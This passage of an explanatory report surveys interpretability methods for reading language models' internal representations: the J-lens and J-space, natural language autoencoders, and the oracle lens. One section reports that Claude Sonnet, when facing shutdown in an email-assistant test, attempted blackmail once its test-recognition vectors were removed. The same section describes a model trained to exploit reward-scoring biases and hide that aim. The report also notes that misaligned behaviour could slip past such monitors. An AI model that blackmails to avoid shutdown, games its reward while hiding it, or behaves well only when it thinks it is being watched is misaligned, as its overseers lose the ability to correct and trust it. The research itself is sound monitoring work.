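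The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so weighted sums of these vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" more narrowly, as the activations that can be produced by adding a few of the vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. To find the J-space part of an activation, they search for the sum of this kind that comes closest to it. This method resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but its vectors come from the model's own weights and vocabulary, so they don't depend on random starting values and each one already has a label. The decomposition still isn't unique, because many of the vectors overlap.

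### One map for every context

Averaging across texts separates a model's general disposition to say a word from what happens in one particular text. It also relies on a single map from activations to words being good enough for all texts. That may not hold if, for example, the same activations affect the later score for "fish" differently in different kinds of text.

| | Effect of x on "fish" | Effect of y on "fish" |
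|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2 | 3 |
| Stories | 2 | −3 |
| Average, used by the lens | 2 | 0 |

The lens gives the activation (1, 1) a score of 2 for "fish" everywhere, although the true effect is 5 in recipes and −1 in stories. The score leaves out y, even though y matters in both.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the average on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these words more reliably than the logit lens with as few as 10 texts in the average, and adding texts up to 1,000 brought only modest gains. Individual Jacobians sometimes included extreme values that could sway the mean, but using medians instead, or fixing attention patterns, made little difference. The map therefore doesn't depend much on which texts go into it. However, these tests compare averages with one another, so they don't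 show that one map suits every text.

Editing experiments give more direct evidence, and the results are uneven. If the vector for "France" means France in every context, swapping it for "China" should change the answer to any question about the country. The team swapped the activation's components along the two vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model ranked the expected answer first after 76 of 192 swaps, and after 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for numbers.

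Swaps mostly failed where the original word's vector had hardly been active. The lens works much better for countries than for numbers. The model may do small sums elsewhere, or it may represent 3 along a different direction from the word "three".

The map also changes with depth, so each layer has its own matrix. In the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through, they show abstract concepts that persist over several tokens, and in the last layers they become a prediction of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. Each model also needs its own lens. The team worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They don't know whether much smaller models have a comparable J-space.

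### Reports and silent reasoning

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" vector for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, since the lens picks out directions that make a model say particular words.

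Questions with a hidden intermediate step are a better test, because the model never says the word that the researchers swap. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in both Sonnet and Opus. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer, and that the swaps did not work only because the "spider" vector might have contained a little of the answer "8".

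The team also asked how much of a concept's influence comes from its J-space part. They built a vector for each concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. They then ran the swaps with each part.

| | Naming a chosen item | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part's share of the vector's variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |
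| Success with lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success with J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with remainder, J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first test counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five answers, and the second if the expected answer came first. In both tests, a small part of the representation had most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest works largely by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. The small part can matter so much partly because the next layer's MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

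The lens can show the intermediate results of a longer calculation in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top-ranked result in Opus was 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet, replacing 21 with 63 led to the answer 133, and replacing 42 with 63 led to 70, both correct for the remaining steps. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

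### Holding a concept and imagining one

The researchers also told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. As it wrote "crookedly", the lens showed "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Without any instruction, the relevant words almost never appeared.

Much of this apparent voluntary control may be priming. Merely mentioning the concept in the prompt put it in the J-space nearly as often as asking the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept put it there at about the same rate. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task reduced its presence, so instructions have some effect.

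A word can rise in the lens because the model was asked to imagine something, even when the text doesn't have that property. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python, and the word "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also fitted a probe for real Python code and removed its J-space component, and that probe hardly moved. Across four such tests, covering programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalisation, the probes stayed within about one standard deviation of their baseline when the model was asked to imagine the property, but moved by three to six standard deviations when the text actually had it.

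A monitor that sees "python" therefore can't tell whether the model takes the code to be Python or is only imagining that it is. The lens can also miss information that a probe detects. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The lens lists words without the relations between them or the model's attitude to them, so it supplies only part of what Chalmers's thought log would need. The reversals of truth readings during role-play are another reason to be cautious about reading a word as a belief.

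### What runs outside the J-space

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in Sonnet's activations beyond what random directions would explain. Typically about 25 lens vectors are active at a time, though many are near-synonyms. Excluding features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the features in an SAE line up with the J-space. Many of the rest track syntax and formatting, such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range.

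The rest of the network can do many tasks without the J-space. The team showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. The model then said "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence doesn't show that the model is using it for a given task.

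Sometimes the word doesn't appear in the lens at all. To break lines at the right width, a model has to keep track of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared while Sonnet was doing this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

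In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version of the test, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected, but translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku model. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

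Probes can also recover a model's final answer from its activations before its written reasoning reaches it, as *Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows. A monitor that reads only the text would detect the answer later. But the model might still change its answer as it writes, so an early reading shows only that the answer is decodable.

Some of a model's processing happens outside the J-space, which seriously limits the lens as a safety tool. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model could become so practised at a misaligned behaviour that the behaviour no longer passes through the J-space, just as line-breaking doesn't. They recommend the lens as one tool among several and do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

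### Assessments that the model doesn't write down

The lens did pick up some things that mattered in safety tests. In one scenario, Sonnet works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Sonnet wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The team removed a set of vectors associated with being tested and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs in which Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13.

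This suggests that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, although it still refused in most of the altered runs. Because the comparison was with an unaltered model, some of the change could come from damage that removing any similar number of vectors would cause.

The researchers also read a model that colleagues had trained to exploit biases in the scoring system used in its training, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of its answers, even for a plain multiplication question. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when the researchers used the logit lens on the original model. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't know the aim would have to notice "reward" in a long list of ordinary words.

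### What the neuroscientists asked for

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that other processes can read. The team claims only that the J-space has similar functions, and they take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

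Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, commented on drafts of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark because it puts the theory in a form researchers can test mechanistically. They accept that the J-space makes information globally available and see preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also raised several doubts, and the Anthropic team ran new analyses in response to some.

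One doubt was whether the J-space shows ignition, the sudden all-or-none switch that accompanies conscious perception in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing this by showing the model stimuli of graded strength. The team then blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As the proportions changed, the activation in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. In layers from about 38% of the way through the network onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

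That result bears on stability as well as consciousness. If middle layers settle on one interpretation, small changes in the input will usually leave the reading the same, and only inputs near the switching point will give unpredictable readings. The switch appeared in the activations as a whole, not only in their J-space part, so it doesn't depend on the lens. But the test covered only country names, and nobody has shown that an assessment such as "dangerous" switches the same way.

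Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. The team gave the model lists of unrelated words and found that only about six were present at any point, or one or two in any single layer. In lists of related words, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. A word in the lens may therefore reflect the general topic rather than a specific thought.

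The team also tested whether two tasks interfere. When the model had to hold a concept in mind and do a sum while copying text, the two rarely appeared at the same token, and the rate at which the answer appeared fell from 95% to 72%. Dehaene and Naccache count this as evidence of limited capacity but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. They see a larger difference in the transformer's lack of recurrent activity, the feedback loops that sustain a thought in the brain, because its layers run in one direction. They add that the transformer's many layers, and the text it writes and rereads, may partly make up for this.

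Anthropic published their comments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), together with a response from four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious: Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and Dillon Plunkett of Eleos AI Research, and Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities. The third commentary came from Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on the Othello and modular addition studies. He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which matters because the main results come from a developer studying its own closed models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also announces open-source code and an online demonstration on open-weight models, so other researchers can run the lens.

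### Descriptions checked by reconstruction

The J-lens can only list single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black". Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead describe an activation in free text. One network writes the description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

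A description can be false even if the second network reconstructs the activation closely from it. Suppose an activation represents late-night drinking, but the first network always describes it as "the user is Russian". If the second network learns to turn that phrase back into the right activation, the reconstruction will be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues point to this risk, which arises because the two networks train together and can adapt to each other's errors.

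A description could also get a high reconstruction score while omitting the part of a concept vector that determines what the model reports. In the naming test, that part, the J-space component, carried only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

These descriptions are hard to check. In one comparison, the team gave an automated auditor 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 represented in six transcripts, and let it consult either NLA descriptions or the J-lens. The two tools did about equally well on four transcripts. In another, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night and the model replied in Russian. According to the NLA, the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian there. The auditor scored 9.9 out of 10 with the NLA and 6.0 with the J-lens. But the benchmark's correct answers came from the earlier NLA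 study, so the scores can't establish which tool was right. Using an NLA to describe other activations wouldn't settle it either, but an intervention might, for example if removing the supposed "Russian" representation made the model answer in English.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce the risk with a related method, the oracle lens. They first train the reconstructing network to turn phrases into directions that predict those phrases. They then freeze it while the describing network learns, so it cannot adapt to the describing network's errors. In Haiku, the resulting phrases explained 31% of the variance in rescaled activations, considerably less than NLAs explain. The researchers suspect, but have not shown, that the phrases contain less invented content.

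### Distinctions that have no word

Longer descriptions are still made of human words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026) objects that some of a model's stable distinctions may match no human concept, so any tool that reports in words would miss them.

In the modular addition networks, for example, a list of everyday words couldn't convey "the cosine of the input at frequency 14". Researchers could describe that state only after they had worked out the algorithm. A large model may contain distinctions that nobody has yet worked out, or that have no short description.

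The J-lens experiments can't rule this out. When the team held the J-space fixed, the remainder of each concept vector had almost no effect. But every concept in that test had a name, such as China or soccer, so the result doesn't show whether anything important lies outside the vocabulary. The lens also seems incomplete even where it works best. The researchers can't make sense of some readings. In the layers where the J-space first becomes readable, the network amplifies some SAE features more strongly than the lens vectors, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the lens captures the workspace only partly.

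Researchers can study a state before anyone has a word for it. They can find a direction with an SAE, check whether it appears again in another SAE fit, and change it to see what the model does. If the direction reliably precedes a harmful action, a monitor can track it, with an arbitrary number as its label. But it is hard to learn what else the direction responds to, because without a concept to test against, researchers can't easily choose new inputs on which its meaning might change.
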